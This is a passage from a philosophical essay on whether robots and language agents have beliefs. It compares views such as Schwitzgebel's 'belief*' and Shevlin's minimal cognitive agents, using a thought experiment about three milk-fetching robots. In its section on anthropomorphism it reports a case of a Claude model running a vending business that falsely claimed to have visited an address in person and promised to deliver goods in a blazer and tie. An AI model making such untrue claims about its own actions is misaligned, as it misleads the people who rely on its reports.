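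So a mixed agent can match a planner across all changes of goal only if its information survives those changes. An agent that does this meets the criterion, if the criterion concerns what the agent can do with its information and not whether it stores facts separately. On that reading, the minimal account isn't biased towards minds structured like ours.

The criteria may still be somewhat biased against agents whose goals never change. An agent with one permanent goal could keep only mixed values, perform as well as a planner, and save the resources needed to store facts separately. Under the minimal account, it would have no beliefs, however well it performed. This seems acceptable because competence and belief are different things. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees more reliably than most people could. But it doesn't follow that the agent's mind is inferior.

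Shevlin imagines aliens with art and industry but none of our emotions or sensations, a case that might seem to defend the division more directly. It is hard to see how we could make sense of these aliens without ascribing at least rough beliefs and desires to them. That may well be true, but it concerns what we need in order to interpret them, and their minds could still work in some way for which we have no words.

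### Chauvinism and liberalism

The philosopher Ned Block named two ways a theory of mind can go wrong about unfamiliar creatures. A theory is chauvinist if it excludes systems that have mental states because they differ from us, and liberal if it includes systems that lack mental states. We can't settle an argument with these labels, since we would need to know which systems have beliefs before we could tell which error a theory makes. The labels are still useful for describing the risks different philosophers are willing to take.

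*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), an abstract submitted to a conference in Utrecht, openly accepts chauvinism. It proposes that an animal has beliefs if some of its representations have a language-like structure and it forms, stores and updates them much as humans do. Signs of such structure include logical inference and abstract representation, for which there is tentative evidence even in bees. Human-like updating includes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to value something more because they worked hard for it. Researchers have reported similar effects in several other species.

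The abstract defends the criteria by claiming that belief is a natural kind, a real grouping that science can discover, like a chemical element. It argues that we know this kind best from humans, so inquiry should start there, and later findings may broaden our idea of it. This is a good reason to look for human features first, but a weaker reason to rule out a creature that lacks them. An agent that updated its information perfectly by Bayes' rule would show no dissonance, so under these criteria it would count as less of a believer because it was more reasonable than we are.

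In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the dispositionalist Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which consist in how someone tends to act, feel and think. He rejects the search for hidden structure. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will normally avoid wearing them, but might put them on to drive away an unwanted suitor. His account therefore also includes decoupling from motivation, as a pattern in what the believer would do.

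Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine people with exactly our dispositions but a different inner architecture. Even if we said that they "schmelieve" things and kept "believe" for ourselves, we would soon want a word for what both groups share. That word would be more useful, because we ask what friends believe in order to know what they will do, feel and conclude. His opponents can answer that the inner architecture is what psychologists want to explain. He agrees that it is worth studying, but thinks the result would be a science of humans or mammals rather than of belief in general.

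Because Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the relevant dispositions, and expects the dispute over machine consciousness to last, he introduces "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently says so when asked
- relies on it when it is relevant to something else
- rarely denies it or claims not to know
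- draws the obvious conclusions from it
- keeps to it unless new evidence turns up

In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. He concluded that the models of that time had beliefs* about common knowledge at most. Those models are now well out of date, so the example is more useful for illustrating the test than for judging newer models.

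Shevlin also wants to avoid tying belief to the mechanisms that produce it in humans. He calls concepts such as nausea deep, because they depend on particular bodily mechanisms, and he thinks belief and desire may be shallow enough to apply to very different systems. He proposes treating language models as "minimal cognitive agents", with some belief-like and desire-like states and perhaps little else. A state could be more or less belief-like along several dimensions, such as how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information in reasoning, and how much feeling is attached to it. Human beliefs also vary along these dimensions. For example, a religious conviction may be part of someone's identity, while a belief about where they left their glasses is easily formed and dropped.

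### The same test for three robots

Suppose Mara has three robots that have each learned to fetch milk from the cellar. The first is model-free and stores only action values. The second searches with a world model that learned to predict camera images. The third is a language agent that keeps notes. While they are charging, Mara moves the milk to the fridge. All three then go to the cellar, and a visitor would naturally say that each one thinks the milk is there.

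The table lists the verdict each view seems to imply. These verdicts are inferences, because *The Lower Bounds of Belief* is about animals and neither Schwitzgebel nor Shevlin discusses all three designs.

| View | Model-free robot | Planner | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal account | Hardly belief-like, because its values are tied to one goal | Belief-like where its predictions serve new goals, less so where it can't revise them | Belief-like where its notes guide many actions and change with evidence; its goals are in doubt |
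| *The Lower Bounds of Belief* | Fails both criteria | No clear sign of language-like structure or human-like updating | Open on both criteria |
| Schwitzgebel on belief | No | In-between at best, unless conscious | In-between at best, unless conscious |
| Schwitzgebel on belief* | No, because its dispositions are too few | Perhaps, for some facts about the house | Yes, for facts on which its words and actions are stable |
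| Shevlin | Low on every dimension | Responds to evidence, but in a narrow domain | Very wide-ranging, but much of what it learns is short-lived |

All of these views rank the model-free robot last and disagree mainly about the planner and the language agent. On the minimal account, a good planner may be a stronger candidate for belief than a language agent that writes accurate notes and then ignores them. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* gives the language agent the better chance of having beliefs because sentences at least look like the right format, although a model may write well-formed sentences without having language-like structure inside.

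Ranking systems on Shevlin's dimensions requires deciding how much each one counts. He considers a chess computer's "beliefs" too confined to one domain to have much in common with ours, and he would presumably say the same of MuZero playing chess. A planner that could find its way around any house would be harder to dismiss. It is reasonable to care about breadth, but breadth is more a measure of how much a system has beliefs about than of whether its states are beliefs, since someone who had spent her life in one room would still have beliefs about the room.

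### A dispute about facts or about a word

One can find out how much of this disagreement is verbal by describing the robots without the word "belief". Everyone could agree, for instance, that the planner uses its record of the cellar when the engineers reward it for fetching wine, that it has no language, and that only further training can correct some of its predictions. If two philosophers agreed on all such facts and still argued over whether the planner believes that the milk is in the cellar, they would be arguing about how to use the word "belief".

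The minimal account and Schwitzgebel's would probably disagree about two robots that have exactly the same dispositions, if one consults a shared record and the other a gigantic table with a separate entry for every situation. Schwitzgebel would treat them alike, while a defender of the minimal account would probably credit only the first with an informational state about the milk. Because the robots' dispositions are the same, no behaviour could show either view to be mistaken. But engineers never see all of a real robot's dispositions, so finding a shared record gives them a reason to expect sensible behaviour in situations they haven't tried. Schwitzgebel can accept the record as evidence without making it part of what belief is.

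Other disagreements are factual. One is whether the language agent is conscious, which nobody knows how to settle. Another is whether belief is a natural kind, and machines may provide evidence about that. In animals, the features of belief might occur together because related species inherited similar brains. Finding some of the features in an animal would then be a reason to expect the rest. Engineers, however, can build one feature without the others. The module that tracked the egg in Kumar and colleagues' experiments had flexible information but no motivation. If machines routinely have some of the features without the others, belief may be a natural kind among animals and still be a poor category for sorting AI systems. Shevlin suggests looking for a broader kind, common to humans and language models, but we would then need evidence that such a kind exists.

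Even a verbal choice can have consequences. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop the asterisk in "belief*" because it is hard to pronounce, until "believe" just means what "believe*" means now. That would be harmless when predicting where a robot will look for the milk, but more of a problem in an argument that establishes belief in this thin sense and then claims moral status on grounds that apply only to the older, richer sense.

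### The risk of anthropomorphism

Loosening the criteria to avoid chauvinism risks the opposite error of seeing human minds where there are none. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* describes anthropomorphism as attributing human psychological, social or normative properties to animals, usually without sound justification. According to the paper, there is nothing unscientific about words like "belief", which psychologists use about people all the time, but applying them to an animal requires evidence that similar behaviour involves the same kind of state.

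Superficial similarity is especially poor evidence with language models because companies design these systems to seem human. Shevlin describes an Anthropic experiment in which a version of Claude ran a vending machine business. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Shevlin also cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in some 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed that a chatbot was conscious. These answers concern consciousness rather than belief, but they suggest that people readily attribute minds to systems that talk.

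Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism can therefore have the same source. If people judge by human likeness, they will give a fluent language agent too much credit and a silent planner too little. As a precaution, the engineers could hide the language agent's messages, move the milk, change what each robot has to fetch, and have judges compare only where the robots go. If the language agent seems to know less about the kitchen without its messages, its fluency accounted for some of the credit it received. The judges should see the messages afterwards, though, because telling Mara that the milk has moved is also a way of using the information.
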